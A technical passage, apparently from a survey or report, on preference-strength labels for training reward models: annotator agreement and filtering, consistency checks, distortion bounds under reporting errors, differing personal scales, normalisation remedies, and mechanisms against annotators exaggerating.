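X and Y differ by two points on two pairs, so their average squared difference is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If their labels were matched at random, the average would be 10. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. X and Z also differ by two points on two pairs, and their kappa is 0.8 as well.

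X and Y always prefer the same answer and disagree only about strength, while X and Z prefer opposite answers on half the pairs. Weighted kappa counts these two kinds of disagreement equally because −1 and 1 are as far apart as 1 and 3. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high weighted kappa how much annotators agree on direction and how much on strength.

Kappa also depends on the choice of weights. If every disagreement counts equally, kappa in this example falls to 0.33. In *Beyond Training* (2026), the same seven pairs of ratings give 0.53 with equal penalties, 0.63 with penalties proportional to distance and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

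Annotator agreement on unfiltered preference labels is moderate at best, as measured by quadratic kappa. Wang and colleagues report 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators chose strength labels directly. Zhang and colleagues report 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where they inferred strength from the difference between two helpfulness ratings, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

*DesignPref* (2025) suggests that people may agree very little on strength once direction is taken into account. Designers each compared 600 pairs of user interfaces and marked each preference as strong or weak. Two designers gave the same label, matching on both direction and strength, 38.6% of the time. They used the strong labels in 24.5% of judgments, so two designers who chose strengths independently would match on strength 63% of the time. If they also agreed on the winner 61% of the time, they would give the same label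 about as often as the designers in the study did.

However, designers in that study agreed more about the winner on the types of screen where they used more strong labels, with a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types. Strength labels may therefore distinguish clear cases from close ones on average, even if two people rarely agree about the strength of a particular preference.

Averaging several people's labels reduces noise. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a reliability of 0.57 for single grades on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.80 for panel averages. Reliable averages are enough when the goal is average utility, provided that the errors cancel out.

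### What filtering does to agreement

The published agreement figures for NVIDIA's datasets are much higher than 0.489 because they were calculated from the labels left after filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues applied their two-point limit to the three most similar labels, which removed 10% of pairs. Excluding pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it further, to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected labels from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions and applied the same limit. Its kappa is 0.890 overall, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual tasks to 0.897 for code.

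*HelpSteer2* (2024) filtered labels and also removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others. This helped raise the kappa for helpfulness ratings to 0.706.

Filtering can make random labels score almost as high on agreement as NVIDIA's real labels, according to a simple calculation that does not come from a published source. Suppose three annotators label every pair at random, choosing each of NVIDIA's six labels equally often. Their kappa is 0. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three labels are within two points of one another, kappa rises to 0.83. If the developer also removes pairs whose average rounds to zero, kappa rises to 0.86.

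If three annotators chose labels at random, the filter would drop 72% of the pairs, which would alert the developer. But with five, it would drop none, because at least three must prefer the same answer, and labels on the same side of NVIDIA's scale are never more than two points apart. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 is therefore much better evidence that the annotators agree than any of the later figures.

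Filtering can also hide real differences in taste. Suppose five people from the 60/40 population judge each pair. If at least three of them prefer A, the three most similar labels are all "A slightly better". Otherwise, they are all "B much better". The filtered data would have a kappa of 1, which indicates perfect agreement, and the minority's opinion would appear on only 32% of pairs, although 40% of people hold it.

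The same filter affects a test by Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They asked whether strong labels from some HelpSteer3 annotators predict which answer another annotator prefers. They checked 7,165 individual labels, using only cases where the other annotators agreed on which answer was better. The individual labels matched that preference 96% of the time when the other annotators' labels were weak and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong.

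The 100% was unavoidable because NVIDIA had already limited each pair to three labels within two points of one another. If two labels average more than 1.5 in favour of one answer, a third label favouring the other answer would be at least three points from one of them, so the filter would have removed that label or the whole pair. The test would be informative on the unfiltered labels.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

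Developers might instead keep disputed items and remove unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an indirect measure of inconsistency:

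1. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the themes on which all three models agreed.
2. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the person's ratings.
3. They divided it by the average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, then repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

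These changes total 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which appears to be the source of the headline figure. Removing the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. The simulation did not test removing a randomly chosen half, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

More seriously, the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgments. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ in severity will tend to have a high ratio, while someone who rates all five at 90 because of the topic will have a low one. The filter would be more likely to remove the first person, even if they would repeat every rating exactly.

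The people the filter removes also have different opinions from those it keeps. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as bias caused by inconsistency. It could equally mean that people who consider each prompt in detail find fewer of them harmful, in which case the filter removes their point of view from the data.

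The researchers' comparison of differently worded prompts comes closer to testing whether ratings are repeatable. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for one pair of prompts and 24% for another, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One version of the reactor prompt mentioned "ignoring alarms", and its average rating was 15 points higher, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

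### Labels that fit together

Without repeating any questions, a developer can check whether any set of utilities fits all of one person's labels. If A is better than B by 0.2 and B is better than C by 0.3, then A must be better than C by 0.5. If the thresholds between labels are fixed, the label for A over C should therefore be at least as strong as each of the other two. If someone marks A "much better" than B and B "slightly better" than C, but A only "slightly better" than C, no utilities can fit all three labels.

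*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by checking whether their preferences and ties among three items contradict each other. Unlike repeating a question, this test does not require the annotator to have forgotten an earlier answer. Adding strength labels would make the test stricter.

Current preference datasets contain almost no suitable triples. Khorasani and colleagues examined the training data from two NVIDIA datasets after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have only one pair of answers. In HelpSteer3, 644 of 22,756 prompts have more than one pair, but only one has comparisons that form a closed loop. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared all three pairs in each set, which gives about 510 triples, but they did not report strength. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether strength labels for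 model answers are consistent with each other.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) checks the consistency of pooled votes using the fact that reward gaps must add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies reward gaps of 0.41 each. A should then lead C by 0.81 and win 69% of their comparisons. If A wins only 55%, no rewards fit all three results. Xing found violations of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise.

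Those votes came from many people, so each person could still have been consistent. Xing offers another explanation, that people notice some differences more easily than others. An answer with a subtle but dangerous error might win half its comparisons because few people spot the error. Strength labels could have the same problem, since an annotator might choose "slightly better" for a small difference or for a large one they only partly noticed.

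### Noise or information?

NVIDIA treats large disagreements about preference strength as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. If so, removing unusual labels brings the data closer to people's real preferences. But annotators may also disagree because they want different things, in which case removing unusual labels discards the information that a developer needs to calculate average utility.

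Zhang and colleagues support the second reading. In samples of disputed pairs, they found that taste or an unclear prompt contributed to over 75% of the disagreements. The preferred amount of detail was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. But a plausible reason for two people to disagree does not prove that either would give the same label again.

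Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement is systematic, because people's backgrounds and values help predict how harmful they find a prompt. The effects are small. Annotators' traits explain 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model includes interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explain 27%. Much of the remaining variation could be noise or tastes that the survey did not measure.

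Repeated labels would help to distinguish noise from lasting differences between annotators. Suppose one person's labels for the same pair have an average squared difference of 1, while labels from two different people have an average squared difference of 4. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, noise accounts for a quarter of the disagreement between people and lasting differences account for the rest. If both figures were 4, all the disagreement would be noise.

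The drug-discovery study allows a rough version of this calculation. Weighted kappa was 0.69 for people's agreement with themselves and 0.59 for their agreement with one another. Relative to chance, people therefore disagreed with themselves about three quarters as much as they disagreed with others, which suggests that most of the disagreement was noise. The similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* suggest the opposite. People nearly repeated their own ratings, but agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Neither study measured preferences between answers, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement in strength labels is noise.

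Annotators can differ consistently for reasons other than taste. Someone who always interprets "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent labels but answer a different question from everyone else. Annotators may also learn different habits from their employers. In HelpSteer3, the labels that Scale AI collected cluster around "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, cluster around no preference. NVIDIA suggests that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual tasks were easier and produced smaller differences. A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving both groups the same pairs of responses. To test whether an annotator gave a weak label because they overlooked a difference between the responses, the developer could point it out and ask again.

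Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats, so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answers, and using 15 to 20 repeats per person to measure individual consistency. That many repeats would be impractical for HelpSteer3, which retains only about 19 labels per annotator on average. But a few repeats from each person would be enough to estimate how much of the overall disagreement is noise.

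## How reporting errors and differing scales affect distortion

Strength reports don't have to be exact to lower distortion. Amanatidis and colleagues remark that all their upper bounds still hold, with worse constants, if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth. Real labels can violate this condition in several ways, and may do so even without mistakes when people use a scale differently.

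### Errors within a fixed factor

Suppose each person reports a value for every option, and each report is between 1/c and c times the true value. The developer picks the option y with the highest reported total, while x is the option with the highest true total. Then

true total of y ≥ (reported total of y)/c ≥ (reported total of x)/c ≥ (true total of x)/c².

The first step holds because no report is more than c times the truth, the second because the developer picked y, and the third because no report is less than 1/c times the truth. Distortion is therefore at most c² for any number of people and options, whether or not utilities are normalised. If reports can be off by a factor of 1.5, the bound is 2.25. Distortion reaches this bound if everyone values x at 0.9 and y at 0.4 but reports 0.6 for both, and the developer picks y, which the tied totals allow.

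The same bound holds for reported differences between two answers, if everyone correctly reports which answer they prefer. If A wins, its supporters' reported total is at least as large as that of B's supporters. A's supporters truly gain at least 1/c times their reported total, and B's supporters truly lose at most c times theirs. B's supporters therefore lose at most c² times what A's supporters gain, so distortion is at most c² by the same argument as for weighted losses.

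Multiplying every report by the same factor does no harm, because the winner stays the same. The bound depends on how much the ratio of reported to true value varies between reports, and here that ratio can be anywhere from 1/c to c.

When each person reports values for only their k favourites among m options, errors also multiply the distortion bound of 1 + (m − 1)/k by c². For ten options, three reported values and c = 1.5, the bound rises from 4 to 9. Flanigan and colleagues study voters who consider everyone's welfare when they rank options. If those voters misjudge their own utilities or other people's welfare, the distortion bounds also worsen gradually, by constant factors that depend on the size of the errors.

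A distortion bound of 2.25 is well below the floor for plain comparisons, which is about 5 at a choice sharpness of β = 10. Brodkey and colleagues show that this floor remains even if the developer chooses which pairs to compare as the answers come in. The guarantee for strength reports would become worse than 5 only if the reports were off by a factor of more than 2.24.

But the two figures assume different things about how people choose. At β = 10, a user whose utilities differ by 0.05 picks the worse answer 38% of the time, whereas the bound for reported differences assumes that nobody ever picks the worse answer. The floor also depends on β and the number of answers. Below β = 4.4, it is less than 2.25, so Nash learning from plain comparisons has the better guarantee. With only two answers, the population used to derive the floor gives a ratio of 1.67 at β = 10 instead of 5.

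### Errors that break the bound

The first problem is that the weakest label covers utility gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose three labels divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and have weights of 1, 3 and 5, proportional to the steps' midpoints. Ninety people prefer A by 0.001, ten prefer B by 1, and each person gets zero utility from the answer they like less. If everyone labels correctly, A wins by 90 to 50, although B's average utility is about 111 times as high. Using the midpoint of the lowest step, about 0.167, overstates each of the ninety gaps by a factor of 167.

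Adding an "about the same" option with no weight creates the opposite error, as a fixed threshold does. If the option covers gaps below 0.1, one person who prefers B by 0.11 outvotes 99 people who prefer A by 0.09. Discarding weak labels in training has the same effect, though it is suitable for a test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on "much better" choices because participants did not reliably repeat their "slightly better" ones.

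Errors that a whole group shares are harder to detect. Suppose sixty people prefer A by 0.3 and forty prefer B by 0.6, so B should win 24 to 18. If each report is independently 50% too high or too low, with equal probability, the chance of picking A is below 1%, and it falls further as more people report. If all of A's supporters instead overstate by 50%, perhaps because they work for a company that trained them to use strong labels freely, A wins 27 to 24, and a larger sample with the same error gives the same result.

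A few people who always use the top label can also dominate a weighted loss. Suppose 88 people prefer A by 0.3 and mark it "slightly better", while 12 prefer B by only 0.05 but mark it "much better". With INF's weights of 1, 3 and 10, B wins by 120 to 88, although the total preference for A is 44 times as strong. The top-label group needs just over 9% of the labels to win against "slightly better" labels. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, it needs more than 25%. Under the margin loss with non-negative margins, it needs more than a third, so the margin loss protects better against this kind of annotator.

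In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) assume that people's rankings are reliable, that each person's utilities sum to 1, and that reported values may be wrong by any amount. They prove that if a deterministic method's distortion stays finite however wrong the reports are, its distortion must be at least m − 1 even when the reports are right.

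The proof uses the rankings from the earlier ten-option example, in which everyone ranks T second. Suppose everyone reports 0.5 for their favourite and 0.5 for T. If the reports are right, T is nine times as good as any other option. But T may be worthless if the reports are wrong. A developer who wants to guard against that has to pick someone's favourite instead, which is only one-ninth as good as T if the reports are right.

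A deterministic method can reach a distortion of order m when the reports are right only if its distortion is of order m³ when they are wrong. A method that ignores the reports can achieve order m² in both cases. The developer can avoid most of the tradeoff by tossing a coin between the option with the highest reported total and the winner of a good ranking rule. Distortion is then at most 2 if the reports are right, and at most twice the ranking rule's distortion if they are wrong.

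### Personal cut-points

Annotators who make no mistakes may still differ on where "much better" begins. *VetScore* (2026) measured this kind of difference among annotators who rated how much harm false claims in veterinary advice could do. It fitted a statistical model that separates each claim's potential harm from each annotator's use of the scale. The annotators were similarly sensitive to differences in harm, but their cut-points, where they moved from one rating to the next, differed substantially. The researchers used the fitted cut-points to adjust the ratings before combining them.

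This works when everyone is judging the same quantity. If annotators also have different utilities, the labels alone do not show whether someone chose a stronger label because of a strong preference or a low cut-point. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.1 and C to D by 0.3, and uses "much better" for gaps above 0.2. A second person has gaps of 0.3 and 0.9 for the same pairs, and uses "much better" above 0.6. Both label the first preference "slightly better" and the second "much better", although the second person's preferences are three times as strong. Labelling more pairs would not reveal the difference if all of the second person's gaps and cut-points were three times as large as the first person's.

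Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated how 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset use its 100-point scale. The method predicts a person's rating as

rating = slope × reward + offset,

where the reward comes from a shared reward model and the slope and offset are personal. Most people rate few answers, so their estimates are unreliable, and the method moves each one towards the average. The weight on a person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. If V is three times τ², the result is one quarter the person's own estimate and three quarters the average.

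The typical prediction error was 25.5 points when everyone shared one slope and offset, and 23.3 when each person had their own. Fitting each person separately without the adjustment gave an error of 23.7, so most of the gain came from allowing personal scales. Raj also found that much of the improvement came from the offsets and would have appeared even if the reward scores had been shuffled. Offsets don't affect estimated preference strength, because they cancel when a developer subtracts one of a person's ratings from another. Slopes do affect it, but a steep slope could mean either that someone likes to use the whole scale or that they care more about the answers.

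Unknown cut-points also increase the number of people a developer needs. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) assume that all users agree on the order of n items but answer yes or no according to their own hidden thresholds. A user's answers distinguish two items only if that user's threshold lies between them. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking takes on the order of n² users, while on the order of n log n comparisons are enough for a complete ranking. For 100 items, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 users against fewer than 700 comparisons. The expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, because two items may be so close that almost nobody's threshold separates them.

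The developer needs even more users if thresholds are rare where items are common. If the items occupy only half the range while thresholds are spread evenly across all of it, the developer needs about twice as many. Thresholds must still vary in this model, because users with identical thresholds could sort the items into at most two groups. The same would be true of "much better" marks, which sort preferences instead of items. Villemaud and colleagues don't allow for users who disagree about the order, which would make the problem harder.

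Scores can be useful despite differing scales. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that a method using scores can outperform every method that uses only the rankings they imply, even if an adversary chooses each reviewer's scale. For example, suppose a strict reviewer would give a good item 0.2 and a bad one 0.1, while a lenient reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.8. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. Picking the item with the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. If the developer instead picks each item with probability (1 + its score − the other score)/2, the chance of picking the good one is 0.2 when the strict reviewer has it and 0.9 when the lenient reviewer does, an average of 0.55. The advantage is small, and it requires the reviewers to agree about which item is better.

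### Putting people on one scale

To add up strength across people, a developer has to treat something as equal for all of them. The main remedies for differing scales make different choices:

| Remedy | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|
| Dividing by each person's spread | How widely people's true preferences vary in strength |
| Fixed budget of strength | The total stake each person has in the pairs they judge |
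| Money | The utility of a dollar |
| Fixed anchor answers | The difference in value between two reference answers |

The earlier bound for weighted losses applies to all four. If the quantity in the right-hand column varies by at most a factor of c between people, and they otherwise report accurately, choosing the option with the highest total has a distortion of at most c, or exactly 1 if the quantity is the same for everyone.

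Dividing each annotator's labels by their standard deviation can erase the differences in strength that the labels are meant to record. Suppose the annotators in the 60/40 example also judge many other pairs, and their preferences go in either direction equally often. The preferences of A's supporters always have size 0.1, and those of B's supporters always have size 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every label into 1 or −1, so the result is a majority vote, which A wins.

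Whitfill and Slocum justify this division with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which model that person prefers. But when utilities are added across people, using a different constant for each person can change whose preferences prevail. This doesn't affect the case they study, which has a single developer, but in a population, choosing the constants means deciding how much each person should count.

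People probably differ in how much they care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted each participant's preferences separately in four datasets. In decisions about allocating kidneys and donated food, participants differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, while in trolley problems and choices between language-model answers they also disagreed about the direction. However, the researchers inferred strength from how consistently people chose, so a participant with weak fitted preferences may have cared less or just been less attentive.

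A moral argument for normalising anyway is that it gives each voter an equal say. Aziz also points out that if an option has a distortion of at most d under normalised utilities, no other option could give everybody more than d times as much utility, whatever their true scales. But this guarantee is weak when people disagree. In the 60/40 example, both answers satisfy it even for d = 1, because switching between them always makes someone worse off.

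Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, avoids numbers by asking people only whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d. Each person's answers give a ranking of their preferences from weakest to strongest. When two people's rankings have the same number of levels, Gerasimou assumes that the person who ranks a preference higher feels it more strongly.

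This assumption also ignores differences in how much people have at stake. Suppose one person values A, B and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and another values them at 0.01, 0.05 and 0. The first person's preference for A over B is the weakest of their three, while the second person's preference for B over A is the middle one of theirs. The rule therefore treats the second person's preference as stronger, although the utility gap is only 0.04 for them and 0.1 for the first person. As a result, the rule scores B above A, even though A has the higher average utility.

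A fixed budget might give each annotator 100 points to spread over ten pairs. Annotators could no longer mark every pair "much better" and would have to consider which differences matter most. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a budget for willingness to pay. However, the points a pair receives would depend on the other pairs in the set. An annotator who sees one dangerous medical error and nine spelling mistakes might give the medical error 91 points. If all ten pairs contained equally dangerous errors, each would get 10. Assigning pairs at random would even out such differences between annotators, but an important pair would still tend to get fewer points when the others were important too.

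Money is a familiar unit, but its value depends on wealth. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.01 in utility to a rich annotator and 0.05 to a poor one. If the rich annotator prefers A by 0.1 and the poor one prefers B by 0.3, the rich one would offer $10 for A and the poor one $6 for B. A would win, although the preference for B is three times as strong. Dividing payments by each person's spread would correct for wealth but would have the drawback described above.

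*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) makes the more basic objection that people's utilities are comparable only when a single unit could underlie all of them, and that utilities expressed in money may have no such unit. In its example with three households, money-based utilities sum to −1.55 for policy A and −1.31 for policy B, which favors B, but a different choice of unit favors A.

Anchors fix the scale by giving every answer the same reference points. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model an answer's utility as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Comparisons between answers cannot determine the scale of this model, because doubling all the means and spreads leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no labels per answer are enough to fix the scale if they record whether the answer's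 utility exceeds each of two different fixed thresholds. For example, if an answer's utility exceeds 0.4 for 84% of people and 0.6 for 50%, its mean must be 0.6 and its spread about 0.2.

These labels contain information that a majority vote lacks. In the 60/40 example, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, A exceeds 0.3 for 60% of people and 0.8 for nobody, while B exceeds 0.3 for everyone and 0.8 for 40%, so B is better by this measure. But the bell-curve model also assumes that the answer with the higher mean wins most comparisons, which is false here. Since the method trains on comparisons and anchor labels together, the comparisons would favor A and the anchor labels would favor B, and the winner could depend on their relative weight.

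Adding anchors improved reward models on four datasets with split preferences. The anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the experiments did not test whether people share thresholds. A developer could approximate shared thresholds by showing everyone the same poor answer and the same good answer, and asking how each new answer compares with them. If some people value the difference between these two answers at 0.4 and others at 0.6, distortion is at most 1.5, provided people place the new answers accurately.

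Some evidence suggests that anchors make scores more stable. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* chose as anchors paintings on which experts' ratings agreed, then used two methods to calculate scores for the rest from comparisons. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without anchors. However, experts who give a painting the same rating may still care about it to different degrees.

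### Exaggeration

Under a weighted loss, annotators can increase their influence on the model by marking their preferred answer "much better" every time. In the 60/40 example with weights of 1, 2 and 3, B wins by 120 to 60 when everyone labels honestly. If A's supporters exaggerate, A wins by 180 to 120. B's supporters cannot counter this by exaggerating too, because they already use the strongest label. When everyone exaggerates, the result is a majority vote, as with random thresholds.

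Paid annotators may not care enough about the finished model to exaggerate their preferences. They could even have an incentive not to. Anyone who expects the developer to remove annotators who often disagree with others, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, has a reason to report what they think others will say. Exaggeration is a more serious concern when the people giving feedback also use the model or belong to organisations with an interest in its answers.

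Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest annotator can make an existing method for maximising average utility choose an almost worthless model. In their example, the annotator disagrees with everyone else and claims to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that any method under which honesty is always an annotator's best strategy may achieve as little as 1/k of the best average utility, where k is the number of annotators. In the worst case, such a method has to follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

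They propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's reward function separately and takes the median of the estimates, with an allowance for uncertainty. Exaggerating a report that is already above the median does not move the median. Under their assumptions, annotators have little to gain from lying, and the method approaches the best model as annotators and data increase. But the median also ignores honest reports of strong preferences. In the 60/40 example, the median gap is 0.1 in A's favour, so A would win.

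Voting theorists have studied the same problem for elections in which voters give each option a score. Adding up the scores maximises average utility if voters are honest, but gives them a reason to lie. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) examines how close a rule can come to that maximum without giving voters a reason to lie. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) improves the guaranteed share of the maximum from order m^(−3/4) to order m^(−2/3) for m options. Ignoring constants, the corresponding distortion for 1,000 options falls from 178 to 100.

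Another way to prevent exaggeration is to stop asking how strong people's preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a vote on each question is safe from manipulation if it uses only the direction of people's preferences. Choosing a person at random and following their preferences is also safe from manipulation, but the researchers prove that this method has unlimited worst-case distortion. The worst case again occurs when a minority with strong preferences opposes a majority with weak ones. This pattern did not arise in the researchers' four datasets, so the loss there was limited.

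Budgets make it harder to exaggerate but don't remove the incentive. Suppose an annotator cares a lot about one pair on which everyone agrees and slightly about another on which the vote is close. They would have more influence on the outcome by spending all their points on the second pair, but that would misrepresent what they care about. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for groups that each report a reward for every answer. Even if each group's rewards must sum to 1, a group that values its least-preferred answer above zero can gain by reporting a lower value for that answer and a higher one for its favourite. A group with true values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 might report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

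Payments can make honest reporting the best strategy. Under a rule Sun and colleagues adapt from auctions, each group pays for the loss its report imposes on the others. Suppose one group prefers B by 0.7, while two others prefer A by 0.1 and 0.3. B wins, and the first group pays 0.4, the total the others lose. If the first group actually preferred B by only 0.3, claiming 0.7 would mean paying 0.4 for a gain of 0.3. Sun and colleagues show that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when the reports contain small errors.

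They have in mind groups such as hospitals or company departments that share the cost of training a model. Charging individual annotators would be less practical, though a developer could subtract the payments from what it pays them. The payments would also have to be in money, so a poor annotator with a strong preference might report a weaker one to avoid the charge.
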